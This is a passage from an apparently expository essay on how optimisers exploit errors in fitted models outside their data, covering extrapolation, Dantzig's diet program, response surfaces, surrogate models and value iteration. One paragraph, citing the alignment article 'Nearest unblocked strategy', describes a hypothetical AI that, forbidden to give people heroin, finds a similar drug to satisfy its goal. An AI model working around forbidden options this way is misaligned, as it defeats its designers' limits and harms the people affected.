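The models with slower-growing features make much smaller errors than the cubic, and most of them lead to a good choice. But the two models with saturating features, which differ only in one constant in the denominator, give very different predictions for large amounts of garlic. As x grows, the first prediction approaches −4 and the second approaches 36, while the true value approaches 0. The second model is the most accurate in the table at ten cloves, yet it makes the program choose the largest amount allowed whenever that limit exceeds about 16 cloves. Both models fit the four readings exactly, so we can't tell from those readings which constant is right.

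The spline chooses well only because the readings extend past the true peak, so its last piece slopes downwards. If the readings had stopped at two cloves, the spline would have ended with an upward slope of 0.125 and the program would have chosen the limit. Holding the score constant beyond the data is safer, but it would give the holiday-lover no reason to take more than three weeks. The program chooses a point outside the data whenever a score there exceeds the best score inside it, and a fairly small error can be enough to cause this.

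Machine-learning methods also differ in how they predict outside their data. Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, contrast random forests, which average many decision trees and give constant predictions outside the data, with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula and often produces extreme values there. They tested whether a model extrapolated better when trained on artificial data that another model had generated in sparsely covered regions. On six datasets, this often helped symbolic regression, but the benefit depended on the dataset and on which model generated the data. On one dataset, artificial data from a symbolic formula increased a neural network's error by 73% and reduced a random forest's by 13%. The artificial points were close to the sparsest tenth of the training data, so this was a much milder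 test than going from four cloves to ten.

### Assumptions that allow extrapolation

Any guarantee outside the data depends on an assumption about the true relationship. In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) note that modellers of insurance losses and fire risk often hold predictions constant above the largest observation or leave out cases beyond it. Their method transforms the input and output so that their relationship is approximately linear near the edge of the data, extends that line, and then reverses the transformation. This works for a broad class of models, but it relies on assumptions about the distributions of the inputs and the noise. They don't claim that any one method is best for every application.

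Buriticá and Engelke also describe a more cautious method by Pfister and Bühlmann, which uses limits on the slope inside the data to calculate a range of possible values outside it. Between zero and four cloves, the slope of the true garlic curve lies between −0.31 and 2.5. If the slope stays within those limits, then starting from a utility of 2 at four cloves, the utility at ten cloves must lie between 0.1 and 17. This range contains the true value and excludes the cubic's prediction of 42.5. But we can't tell from it whether ten cloves are better than two, because the two-clove pot's utility of 2.5 also falls inside the range.

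Information from elsewhere can narrow the range. Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, propose using an "anchor", a rough approximation of the truth outside the data with a known maximum error, which might come from physics or an older model. They move the fitted prediction just far enough to bring it within that maximum error of the anchor, and prove that this never increases the prediction's error if the stated maximum is correct.

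Suppose the analyst has good reason to believe that the utility of ten cloves is within 2 of 1. The correction lowers the cubic's prediction from 42.5 to 3, and the error from 41.5 to 2. But 3 is still more than the 2.5 for two cloves, so a program choosing between two cloves and ten would still pick ten. If the anchor were accurate to within 1, the corrected prediction would be 2 and the program would choose correctly. Hay and Sharon warn that an error limit set too low can exclude the truth, so the analyst can't just keep lowering the limit until the answer looks sensible.

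The most optimistic results come from Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*. Earlier guarantees usually added a penalty for the distance between the training data and the new cases, which made them useless for large shifts. Adcock and colleagues identify functions of many inputs for which the error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, even well beyond the training range. In one experiment, a neural network trained on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing kept improving on inputs outside the training range, though more slowly than on inputs within that range. The guarantee bounds the largest error anywhere in the extended region, so it applies to any point an optimiser picks there.

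These functions must be smooth enough to extend into the complex numbers, and they must become smoother from each input to the next. Many equations in physics have solutions like this, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same of a person's tastes. Adcock and colleagues call the required smoothness a strong assumption, and the advantage they find applies to problems with many inputs. With a single input, polynomial fits can converge very fast outside the data, but only by becoming exponentially sensitive to noise. Controlling that sensitivity slows the convergence sharply. For the garlic curve, with readings between zero and four cloves, Adcock and colleagues' general condition allows stable extrapolation only up to about 4.24 cloves.

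## Dantzig's diet and the choice of corners

The garlic program had only one quantity to choose. With many quantities, an optimiser can end up at an extreme even if the model has no curved terms. The American mathematician George Dantzig found this out in the early 1950s, when he let a computer plan his meals.

Dantzig had invented the simplex method, a procedure for solving linear programs. A linear program finds the quantities that make a weighted sum as large or as small as possible, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as total calories. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls that his doctor told him to lose weight and he decided to eat whatever a linear program prescribed. The program covered over 500 foods and limited him to under 1,500 calories a day. Because dieters are always hungry, he wanted to maximise "the feeling of feeling full". He scored each food by its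 weight minus its water content, so a kilogram of food that was 90% water counted for 0.1.

Dantzig assigned these weights himself, after much thought. He didn't fit them to anyone's choices or hunger ratings, so there was no range of data for the program to go beyond. But dry weight is a plausible guide to how filling an ordinary meal is, and nobody had checked whether it worked for other meals.

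### The menus

The first menu was a bit weird but conceivable, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a very weak acid with no water in it, so every extra gallon counted as more filling food, and he decided that vinegar wasn't a food. *Optimized Diet*, a textbook retelling, gives the amount as only "several liters".

The next day's menu called for 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited the program to three cubes a day, which he says was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

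The third menu included two pounds of bran a day. Dantzig's wife, Anne, doubted he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, so he limited the bran too. The fourth menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. By then Anne had had enough. She put him on her own diet, using the good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

The vinegar figure suggests a second data error. Five hundred gallons is about 1,900 litres, which fits under 1,500 calories only if the data gave vinegar less than one calorie per litre. Real vinegar has nearly 200. If Dantzig remembered the amount correctly, fixing the water content alone would not have helped. A litre would have scored about 0.05 instead of 1, but that is still some 60 grams of dry weight per calorie, compared with less than one gram for ordinary dry food. He mentions no data errors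 behind the bouillon, the bran or the molasses.

### Why the optimum is at a corner

Suppose there are only two foods, bran and molasses, each with 250 calories per 100 g, so the calorie limit allows 600 g in total. Let 100 g of bran score 0.90 and 100 g of molasses 0.88. The feasible set is a triangle whose corners are no food, 600 g of bran and 600 g of molasses. Replacing 100 g of molasses with bran adds 0.02 to the score regardless of how much bran is already in the diet, so the program chooses 600 g of bran and no molasses.

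Lecture notes from Purdue University define a corner as a feasible point that doesn't lie between two others, and state the general theorem: if a linear program has a solution, there is one at a corner. To see why, start at any other point. There must be a line through it along which we can move a little in both directions without breaking a limit. The score changes at a constant rate along this line, so in at least one direction it doesn't fall. Move that way until a new limit stops us, then look for another line that keeps to all the limits reached so far. Each step removes some freedom of movement, so after finitely many steps we are at a corner with at least as high a score. (This assumes that the limits enclose the region on all sides.)

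A corner also leaves most quantities at zero if there are few other limits. With 77 foods, fixing a corner takes 77 binding limits, and "no less than zero" counts as one limit for each food. The first large test of the simplex method, in 1947, looked for the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods with nine nutritional requirements, so at least 68 foods had to be at zero. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 person-days finding the diet, which cost $39.69 a year. The economist George Stigler, who supplied the data, had found a diet by hand that cost 24 cents more. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes his remark that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Dieticians' own cheap diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste and variety.

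A corner can be a mixture of foods if enough requirements bind. *Optimized Diet* calculates the cheapest side dish that supplies set amounts of vitamin A, vitamin C and fibre. The answer is 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of pickled cucumber.

### Jumps between corners

Lowering the score for bran from 0.90 to 0.87 makes the program replace all 600 g of bran with molasses. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on models that feed into decisions, describes the general pattern, in which each corner is the best choice for a cone of weights. Changes within the cone, such as doubling every weight, do not affect the choice, but the choice jumps to another corner as soon as the weights cross into the next cone.

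Liu also gives a limit on the loss from a jump, which is the error in the weights multiplied by the distance between the two choices. If the true score for bran is 0.90, the error of 0.03 can lose at most 0.25, and the actual loss is 0.12 out of 5.4. So when two corners are nearly tied, picking the wrong one does little harm, provided that the true value is linear in the same features. Dantzig's bran and molasses had similar nutritional contents and presumably similar scores, but eating two pounds of bran would affect a person very differently from eating two pounds of molasses. The limit also grows with the size of the feasible set. An error of 0.95 kg per litre in the score for vinegar is harmless in a salad dressing, but over 1,900 litres it overstates the amount of food by 1.8 tonnes.

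As with the garlic cubic and quadratic, a model that predicts better can lead to worse choices. In one of Liu's examples, a driver has two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on the travel conditions, measured by a number x. The least-squares line fits the recorded costs well, but it makes the driver switch routes at x = 4 instead of about x = 1, where the switch should happen. A line that fits much worse overall gets the switching point right. Liu concludes that it is better to collect data near the switching point than evenly across all conditions.

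### Product terms on a box

Adding product terms doesn't necessarily move the optimum away from the corners. Suppose someone likes coffee and likes tea, but not together. Let a and b be the amounts served, each between 0 and 1 pot, with a score of

3a + 2b − 4ab

For any fixed amount of tea, the score is a straight line in a with slope 3 − 4b, so the best amount of coffee is either none or a full pot. The same goes for tea. The best choice is therefore one of the four corners of the square, which score 0 for nothing, 3 for coffee only, 2 for tea only and 1 for both. The program picks a = 1, b = 0. If the weight on coffee drops from 3 to 1.9, coffee alone scores 1.9 and the program switches to a = 0, b = 1.

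*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) uses this one-input-at-a-time argument to prove the result for polynomials with any number of inputs, as long as no input is raised to a power above one. *On Symmetric Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2022) restates it for inputs between 0 and 1. An analyst with twenty inputs can therefore add every product of different inputs, over a million terms, and the program will still have an optimum with each input at its minimum or maximum.

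The feasible set has to be a box, though. If the coffee and tea had to share one pot, so that a + b ≤ 1, a score of ab would be highest at half a pot of each, which is on the boundary but isn't a corner.

### Squares and extreme points

Squared terms allow an optimum in the interior. With x and x² as features, each option is a point (x, x²) on a parabola. The score is linear in the two features, so the corner theorem still applies in feature space. But no point of the parabola lies on a straight line between two others, so every point is an extreme point and can be the optimum. *Lifting the Convex Conjugate in Lagrangian Relaxations* (2021), a paper on optimisation methods, relies on the same property of polynomial features.

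This means that the right weights can make any value of x the best one. To put the optimum at t, use a weight of 2t on x and −1 on x²:

2tx − x² = t² − (x − t)²

The score is highest at x = t and falls on both sides. If the weight on x² is positive, the curve bends upwards and the score can be highest only at an end of the range.

### The highest powers in a large box

The garlic cubic ran to the limit because its highest power had a positive weight. With several inputs, the terms of highest degree still decide what happens in a large box, but their sign can depend on the direction. Write an option as a distance r in a direction v, and group the terms by degree:

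u(rv) = u₀ + r u₁(v) + r² u₂(v) + … + rᵈ u_d(v)

If we divide by rᵈ, every group except the last shrinks towards zero as r grows. *On Polynomial Optimization over Non-compact Semi-algebraic Sets* (Jeyakumar, Lasserre and Li, 2013) uses this step to show when a polynomial has to rise in all directions. For a program that maximises, the signs are reversed. If u_d is negative in every direction, the score eventually falls in every direction, and enlarging the box no longer changes the optimum once the box contains the peak. If u_d is positive in some direction that the box allows, the optimum moves out to the boundary as the box grows.

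The signs of the squared terms aren't enough to tell which case applies. Take

u = 10a + 10b − a² − b² + c·ab

for amounts a and b of zero or more. Each input has diminishing returns by itself. With c = 1, the peak is at a = b = 10. In general it is at 10/(2 − c), so it moves to 100 when c is 1.9 and to 1,000 when c is 1.99. From c = 2 upwards there is no peak, and the program sets both inputs to their limits however large those are. A small change in the weights can therefore move the optimum a long way even without a jump between corners.

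In the borderline case, where u_d is zero in some direction, the outcome depends on the lower-degree terms. *On the Complexity of Testing Attainment of the Optimal Value* (2018) gives an example that, negated for maximising, is −a⁴ − b². The fourth-degree part is zero along the b axis, but the −b² term still keeps the optimum at zero. If +b replaces −b², the program raises b as far as it can.

### Diminishing returns

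Replacing the amounts by their square roots makes the solution to the two-food program a mixture. If the score is 0.90√b + 0.88√m, with b and m in hundreds of grams, each gram of a food adds less to the score than the one before. The best diet is 307 g of bran and 293 g of molasses, where another gram of either food would add the same amount. Lowering the coefficient on bran from 0.90 to 0.87 now replaces only 10 g of bran with molasses, whereas with the linear score it replaced all 600 g.

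Logarithms work similarly, with amounts proportional to the weights when the foods have equal calories. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a diet chosen from 500 foods would include some of every one. Using log(1 + x) avoids this.

Diminishing returns wouldn't have kept the vinegar out of Dantzig's diet. Suppose vinegar, at 0.8 calories per litre, and an ordinary food, at 2,000 calories per kilogram, have equal weights in the square-root model. Vinegar would still supply more than 99.9% of the calories, which would take nearly 500 gallons.

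Energy modellers call the same problem in linear models "penny switching", because a tiny difference in cost can move all the investment to another technology. Lopion, Markewitz and colleagues (2019), in *Cost Uncertainties in Energy System Optimisation Models*, made each technology's investment cost depend on how much capacity is installed. The resulting quadratic model produced a wider and more robust mix of technologies and took only slightly longer to solve.

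Agricultural economists have studied the source of the curvature in more detail. Howitt (1991), in *Positive Mathematical Programming*, observes that farms usually grow more crops than a linear model has binding limits, so the model predicts too few crops. In his example, farmers with five acres grow three acres of wheat and two of oats, even though wheat is more profitable. If wheat earns 100 an acre and oats 80 (the profits are invented), a linear model assigns all five acres to wheat. Analysts often fix this by adding limits that hold each crop close to its observed acreage, but then the model also predicts almost no change when a new policy makes wheat more profitable.

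Howitt assumes instead that the cost of wheat rises with each acre, for example because farmers have to use less suitable land. Since they stopped at three acres, the third acre must have been worth no more than an acre of oats. If the recorded profit of 100 is the average over the three acres, the profit from an additional acre has to fall from 120 at the start to 80 at three acres. If it is the profit at the start, it only has to fall from 100 to 80. The models respond very differently to a wheat subsidy of 10 an acre:

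| Model | Wheat before (acres) | Wheat after (acres) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 5 |
| Linear with added limits | 3 | 3 |
| Rising cost, 100 is the average profit | 3 | 3.75 |
| Rising cost, 100 is the starting profit | 3 | 4.5 |

The last three models all match the observed acreage. In *Positive Mathematical Programming Approaches*, Heckelei, Britz and Zhang (2012) object that a single observation contains no information about the nonlinear terms, which largely determine how the model responds to change. They found that most later applications used outside estimates of how farmers respond to prices. Only a few estimated the curvature from several observations, which is technically difficult.

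### Limits added by hand

Each of Dantzig's repairs dealt with one food after it had appeared on the menu. He limited bouillon cubes rather than salt, so the program could still choose another salty food. He could have set a limit for every food in advance. But if calories were the only other restriction, the program would take the foods in order of score per calorie, each up to its limit, until the calories ran out. All but one of the amounts would be either zero or a limit Dantzig had set, and the objective would determine only the order of the foods.

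*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, describes the same pattern in attempts to fix an AI system's goals. If designers tell a system to make people happy but forbid it to give them heroin, it will probably find another drug with much the same effect. According to the article, this should happen only where there are too many similar options to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer can check every square. Dantzig's 500 foods were closer to noughts and crosses, because with enough patience he could have checked them all.

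The article recommends having the system choose only from options people have approved, rather than from everything they haven't yet forbidden. Anne did something similar when she took the good ideas from the menus and left the rest.

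## Fitted quadratic surfaces in experiments and engineering design

Dantzig found the problem with his bouillon cubes by trying to drink four of them. Around the same time, industrial experimenters were making such tests a routine part of optimisation. The statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson set out the method in their 1951 paper *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*. To raise the yield of a chemical process, an experimenter varies a few inputs, such as time and temperature, fits a formula to the results, and uses the formula to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this response surface methodology, after the response surface, which is the fitted formula pictured as a landscape over the inputs.

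The standard formula uses squares and products as features. For inputs x₁ to xₖ it is

ŷ = b₀ + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ bᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σᵢ<ⱼ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Experimenters usually code each input so that its tested range runs from −1 to 1. *Single response*, part of the statistics handbook from the US standards institute NIST, presents the quadratic model as an approximation for use in a small region that hopefully contains the best operating conditions.

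### Peaks, valleys and saddles

The same model in matrix form is

ŷ = b₀ + xᵀb + xᵀBx

where b lists the weights on the inputs themselves. The curvature matrix B has the weights on the squares along its diagonal and half of each product weight in the other positions. The slope is zero in every direction at the stationary point,

xₛ = −½B⁻¹b

To see what kind of point this is, rotate the axes until the products disappear. With z₁ to zₖ as the distances from xₛ along the new axes, the surface is

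ŷ = ŷₛ + λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λₖzₖ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of B. If they are all negative, xₛ is a maximum and the surface falls in every direction from it. If they are all positive, xₛ is a minimum. If some are positive and some negative, xₛ is a saddle point, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. *Computational Method*, a page of software documentation, adds the case of a zero eigenvalue, where the surface is flat in some direction.

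Take a process with two inputs, a and b, whose fitted yield in percent is

ŷ = 80 + 4a + 2b − 3a² + 0.5b²

The weight on ab is zero, so the eigenvalues are the weights on the squared terms, −3 and 0.5. They have opposite signs, so the surface is a saddle. Its stationary point is at a = 2/3, b = −2, which is outside the tested range and has a predicted yield of only 79.3. The best settings inside the range are a = 2/3, b = 1, with a predicted yield of 83.8, a modest and believable improvement on the 80 at the centre.

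If a program can choose both inputs from −10 to 10, it keeps a at 2/3 and sets b to 10, where the fitted yield is 151%. The fitted yield passes 100%, the highest yield possible, at about b = 4.4. At b = 10, the two terms in b add 70 percentage points to the yield, and 50 of those come from the squared term, which has the smallest weight in the formula.

Noise could easily produce a weight that small. Suppose the data are nine runs, one for each combination of −1, 0 and 1, and each measured yield has an error with a standard deviation of one point. The weight on b² then has a standard error of 0.71, which is larger than the weight. If the true weight were zero, about a quarter of such experiments would give an estimate of 0.5 or more. If the true weight were −0.5, about 8% would still give an estimate that high.

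Suppose it really is −0.5 and the other weights are right. The best yield is then 83.3, at b = 2, and the yield at b = 10 is 51, a full hundred points below the prediction. Yet the true surface and the fitted one never differ by more than one point in the tested range. (Leverage gives the same warning before anyone sees the results. The standard error of the predicted yield is 0.7 points at the best tested settings and 70 points at b = 10.)

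### More inputs, more saddles

A quadratic surface has a peak only if it curves downwards in every direction. With two inputs, the weights on both squared terms must be negative, and the square of the weight on the product term must be less than four times the product of the two squared-term weights. With ten inputs there are 45 product terms, and if the surface curves upwards along even one combination of inputs, an optimiser searching a large range can end up at its boundary.

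How fast do the odds of a peak fall? Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, answer this for random symmetric matrices, whose entries are normally distributed around zero. They are physicists, and one of their motives was to count the stable states in a random landscape of possible universes. The chance that all the eigenvalues are negative is 50% for one input, (2 − √2)/4 or 14.6% for two, and (π − 2√2)/4π or 2.5% for three. For a large number of inputs N it shrinks roughly as

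exp(−N² ln 3 / 4) ≈ exp(−0.275N²)

For ten inputs that is around one in a trillion. The square arises because the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another, like electric charges on a line. Normally about half of them are positive and half negative. Forcing all N to one side of zero means working against the repulsion between every pair, and the number of pairs grows as N². In an earlier letter, *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, Dean and Majumdar checked the constant by simulating matrices with up to about 30 rows. Their estimate was 0.2755, and the exact value is 0.2747.

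Fitted surfaces only partly resemble random matrices. Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, in *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, collected 134 papers published between 1990 and 2014 and refitted 263 surfaces with two to seven inputs. Of these, 197 (75%) were saddles, and the other 66 had a single peak or a single valley. Random matrices of the same sizes would have produced fewer than 25 peaks or valleys.

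A cruder model comes closer. If products played no part and the weight on each squared term were equally likely to be positive or negative, about 57 surfaces would be peaks or valleys. This fits the weights Weese and colleagues found. Relative to their standard errors, the squared terms were on average 2.2 times as large as the products, whereas in the random matrices the product weights are typically 1.4 times as large as the squared ones. Strong products make peaks so rare in the random case. Dean and Majumdar warn that for stationary points of smooth random landscapes, the chance of a minimum falls exponentially with N instead of N². The chance also falls exponentially with N in the cruder model.

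I would not lean hard on either comparison.

The 263 surfaces may not be a representative sample, because several came from the same experiment, experimenters tend to look where they expect an optimum, and failed experiments may never be submitted to journals. The quadratic model showed a significant lack of fit for 89 of them, so some of the saddles probably result from noise or the wrong formula. But an optimiser follows the fitted surface upward regardless of what caused its shape.

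### Fresh experiments

Response surface methodology begins with a first-order model, which has weights only on the inputs themselves. NIST points out that the starting conditions of a new, poorly understood process are probably far from the best ones, and that a first-order model is a good local approximation there. The fitted weights give the direction of steepest ascent. If the weights on a and b are 4 and 2, the experimenter raises a by two units for each unit of b. The experimenter runs new trials at intervals along that line until the yield stops improving, then fits a new model around the best trial. Once the first-order model fits poorly or leads to no further improvement, the experimenter adds squares and products of the inputs.

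Each model therefore has to be accurate only for the next few steps. In the example, suppose the experimenter sets a to 2/3 and tries b = 4, well outside the tested range. The fitted model predicts a yield of 97.3 there. If the true weight on b² is −0.5, the measured yield will be about 81.3, and the 16-point error will be obvious because the measurement error is one point. Extrapolation is dangerous because the error grows with distance from the tested range, but that growth also makes a bad prediction easy to catch if someone runs the trial before relying on it.

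In *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, Box contrasts experimenting in stages with the "one-shot" experiment, which the investigator plans in full at the start, when least is known about the system. In industry, results often came back within days or hours, sometimes minutes, so experimenters could revise their ideas as they went along. SAS's *Introduction to Response Surface Experiments* similarly treats a predicted optimum far from the data as a guide to where to experiment next.

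### Ridge analysis

A saddle has no peak to aim for, so experimenters needed another way to read one. A. E. Hoerl proposed ridge analysis in 1959, and Draper (1963), in *"Ridge Analysis" of Response Surfaces*, gave a simpler derivation. For each distance R from the centre of the experiment, the method finds the settings with the highest fitted yield among all settings at that distance. Those settings satisfy

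(B − λI)x = −½b

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a multiplier that depends on R. Solving for a chosen R directly is awkward. Draper chooses λ first, solves for x, and then calculates R from x. Every λ above the largest eigenvalue of B gives the true maximum at its distance. As λ falls from infinity towards that eigenvalue, R grows from zero without limit.

For the fitted yield above, the equations give a = 2/(λ + 3) and b = 1/(λ − 0.5). The standard errors here assume the same nine runs as before:

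| λ | Distance R | a | b | Fitted yield | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.0 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 82.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 1 | 83.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 2 | 87.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 4 | 97.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 0.56 | 10 | 151.3 | 70.4 |

The last row still shows an impossible yield, but the experimenter approaches it gradually, can see the standard error grow, and must judge where to stop. Draper wrote that the fitted model can be considered accurate only within the region of the experiment, and that solutions which appear only far from it are usually of little interest. The standard errors also assume that the quadratic form is right, so they understate the likely error far from that region.

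SAS analyses a 1961 experiment on the yield of a chemical used in making rubber. The twelve runs covered 4 to 20 hours and 220 to 280 °C, with one coded unit equal to 8 hours or 30 °C. The fitted surface is a saddle with eigenvalues of 2.5 and −10.0. Ridge analysis leads towards longer times and lower temperatures. The fitted yield rises from 82.2% at the centre to 87.7% one coded unit away, at about 18.5 hours and 232 °C, while its standard error falls from 2.7 percentage points to 2.4 and then rises to 3.6. Extra runs in the original experiment confirmed the result.

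The direction was right, but the fitted surface is less reliable than its equation suggests. The best recorded run, at 17.7 hours and 229 °C, had a yield of 85.3%, where the formula gives 87.5%. At 30 hours and 220 °C, the formula gives an impossible yield of 103%. The saddle shape is also doubtful, because the weight on squared time is 1.4 in coded units with a standard error of 3.6, and any value below about −1.5 would turn the saddle into a peak if the other weights stayed the same. SAS also reports a highly significant lack of fit and advises against firm conclusions from this analysis alone. The textbook chapter *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* stresses checking the standard errors of the weights, because they show how far to trust the apparent shape of the surface, and the next experiment depends on that shape.

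### Keeping a learned model near its data

Engineers now often fit a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees instead of a quadratic, and call the fitted model a surrogate because it replaces a slow experiment or simulation. A surrogate can fit much more complicated surfaces, but its behaviour away from the data is harder to predict. Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos (2022), in *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded*, describe several ways to keep the search close to the training data. The optimiser can be restricted to the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. A one-class classifier can instead learn the shape of the region the data cover, which may have gaps and indentations that a convex hull would fill in. A third option is to subtract from the score a penalty that grows with distance from the data.

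The hull is the strictest of these in some ways and too loose in others. Suppose an experimenter varies one input at a time, from the centre to each end of its range. The hull of those runs is a diamond that fills half of the square for two inputs, a sixth of the cube for three, and less than a three-millionth of the box for ten, so it excludes almost every combination of ten inputs. But it includes the point a = b = ½, where the prediction depends on the weight on ab. The data cannot determine that weight, because at least one of the two inputs was zero in every run. The point is in the hull of the inputs but outside the hull of the features, which include ab.

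An average of good designs can also be impossible to build. Circuit designers can build a coil with two or three turns, but the convex hull of those two designs includes a coil with two and a half turns, which may break the manufacturing rules.

*Prediction of High-Performance Computing Input/Output Variability* (Xu, Lux and colleagues, 2020) includes a test of extrapolation that, by the paper's own definition, measures interpolation. The paper studies how much a server's data-transfer speed varies from run to run, and defines extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data. For the test, the researchers set aside 585 of 94,770 configurations, all with high processor frequencies, many parallel threads, 256 KB files and 32 KB records. The training data still included the same frequencies and thread counts for files of 64 KB and 1,024 KB with the same record size. Since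 256 is 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 1,024, every test point is a weighted average of two training points and therefore lies inside the hull.

Distance penalties have a different weakness, which is that someone has to choose their strength. Suppose the program maximises the fitted yield, with a held at 2/3, minus c points for every unit by which b exceeds the tested range. Because the surface curves upwards, the program chooses b = 10 if c is below 7.5 and b = 1 if c is above 7.5. A penalty on the squared distance works better because it can stop the program between these extremes. The program stops at b = 4 if the penalty's weight is 1 and at b = 2 if it is 2, but the nine runs provide no basis for choosing between these weights.

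Schweidtmann and colleagues mention that one research group has used distance from the data both as a penalty and as a bonus. The penalty keeps the search close to known points. In Bayesian optimisation, where the program can request new experiments, the group used the bonus to draw the search towards unexplored regions. A trial there can be very informative, even though a point so far from the data would be a bad final answer.

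### Designing from a fixed dataset

Sometimes there is no next trial, or only one expensive one at the end. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues introduced conservative objective models in 2021 for this situation. Instead of fencing in the optimiser, they change how the surrogate learns. During training, the procedure starts from recorded designs and climbs the current surrogate for some steps, until it reaches a point x⁺ that the surrogate rates highly. It then pushes the score at x⁺ down and the scores of recorded designs up, while still fitting the data. In its simplest form, it minimises

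Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ))² + α[ŷ(x⁺) − average of ŷ over the data]

where α sets the degree of caution. Their surrogates are neural networks, but the effect is easy to calculate for the quadratic. Take the nine runs again, let x⁺ be the point a = 2/3, b = 2, and suppose the true weight on b² is −0.5:

| α | Program's choice (a, b) | Predicted yield | True yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 10 | 151.3 | 51.3 |
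| 0.5 | 0.53, 10 | 108.6 | 51.3 |
| 1 | 0.60, 2.60 | 84.1 | 83.1 |
| 3 | 0.65, 0.29 | 83.0 | 81.9 |

With α = 1, the penalty changes the weight on b² from 0.5 to −0.33, and the program stops within 0.2 points of the best possible yield. The fitted yields at the nine tested settings change by at most 0.65 points, less than the error of a single measurement. A penalty half as strong leaves the surface curving upwards, and the program still runs to the limit. A penalty three times as strong makes the program stop too early, at a lower yield than the best tested settings, which have a true yield of 82.8. A few held-out runs from the tested range couldn't distinguish the first three rows, because their surfaces are too similar there.

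Caution also lowers the yield when the optimistic surface is the right one. Suppose the true weight on b² is 0.5 as far as b = 4, the highest setting the equipment allows. The program with α = 1 would stop at b = 2.6, for a yield of 89.9, when 97.3 was available. A search confined to the tested range would get 83.8 and miss more than 13 points. The experimenter can't tell from the nine runs whether caution has avoided a disaster or given up most of the improvement. If NIST is right that new processes usually start far from their best conditions, large improvements outside the data must be fairly common.

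### The "optimization illusion"

Chip designers ran into the same failure with much more complex models. In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) design the tiny coils and transformers used in 5G and car-radar chips. Accurate electromagnetic simulation of a layout is slow, so designers train a surrogate model on a set of simulated layouts and use it to search for one that meets the target. Song and colleagues describe searches that find a layout with an almost perfect score on the surrogate, but that layout misses the target badly in a full simulation. This can happen even if the surrogate predicts held-out layouts well. They call this the "optimization illusion" and attribute it to searches that leave the region of the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance, where designers most want to search.

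Wrong predictions are harder to spot when a model generates a whole response curve than when it predicts an impossible value, such as a yield of 151%. A program that searches such a model's internal variables can reach curves that no real layout produces, and those curves will still be smooth. In one illustration, the predicted and simulated curves for a coil's efficiency have similar shapes, but the peak has shifted far enough to miss the target.

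Part of the trouble is that designers usually spread their layouts evenly over the possible dimensions, which leaves the resulting performances clustered around common values, with few at the extremes. Song and colleagues therefore look for the layout whose predicted performance is farthest from anything in the dataset, simulate it in full, and add the result to the training data. The prediction may be wrong, but the simulation corrects it and adds data in a part of the range that had little. They also simulate a finished design in full before accepting it.

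The reported results are encouraging but don't measure how often the illusion occurs. On 1,000 simulated transformers, the compact formulas reproduced the electrical response with typical errors of 0.5% to 2.2%. This tests how well the formulas describe known layouts, not how well they guide the search for new ones. In two design examples, the whole method took minutes, while conventional optimisation took hours.

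## Value functions with quadratic features in reinforcement learning

The process engineers and chip designers fitted a model and then searched it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to collect reward over many steps, the search is often part of the fitting. The model is a value function, which gives the expected total future reward from each state. A state is a situation the program can be in, such as a robot's position in a room.

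Value iteration is a standard way to compute one. It starts with a value of 0 for every state, then repeatedly rebuilds each estimate from the best-looking successor:

V_new(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γV_old(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the state it leads to, and γ is the discount factor. If a table holds one number per state and γ is below 1, the estimates converge to the true values, because an error of 1 in a successor's value causes an error of at most γ in the rebuilt estimate. Most problems have too many states for a table, so the program rebuilds the estimates for a sample of states, fits a weighted sum of features or a neural network to those estimates, and uses the fitted model as V_old in the next round.

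Value iteration has this loop because the previous model supplies most of each rating, whereas a preference model is fitted to fixed ratings, like the flat-hunter's thirty. If the previous model overrates one state, as the straight model overrated the warehouse, every state with an action leading there gets an inflated target in the next round, and the states leading to those get one in the round after.

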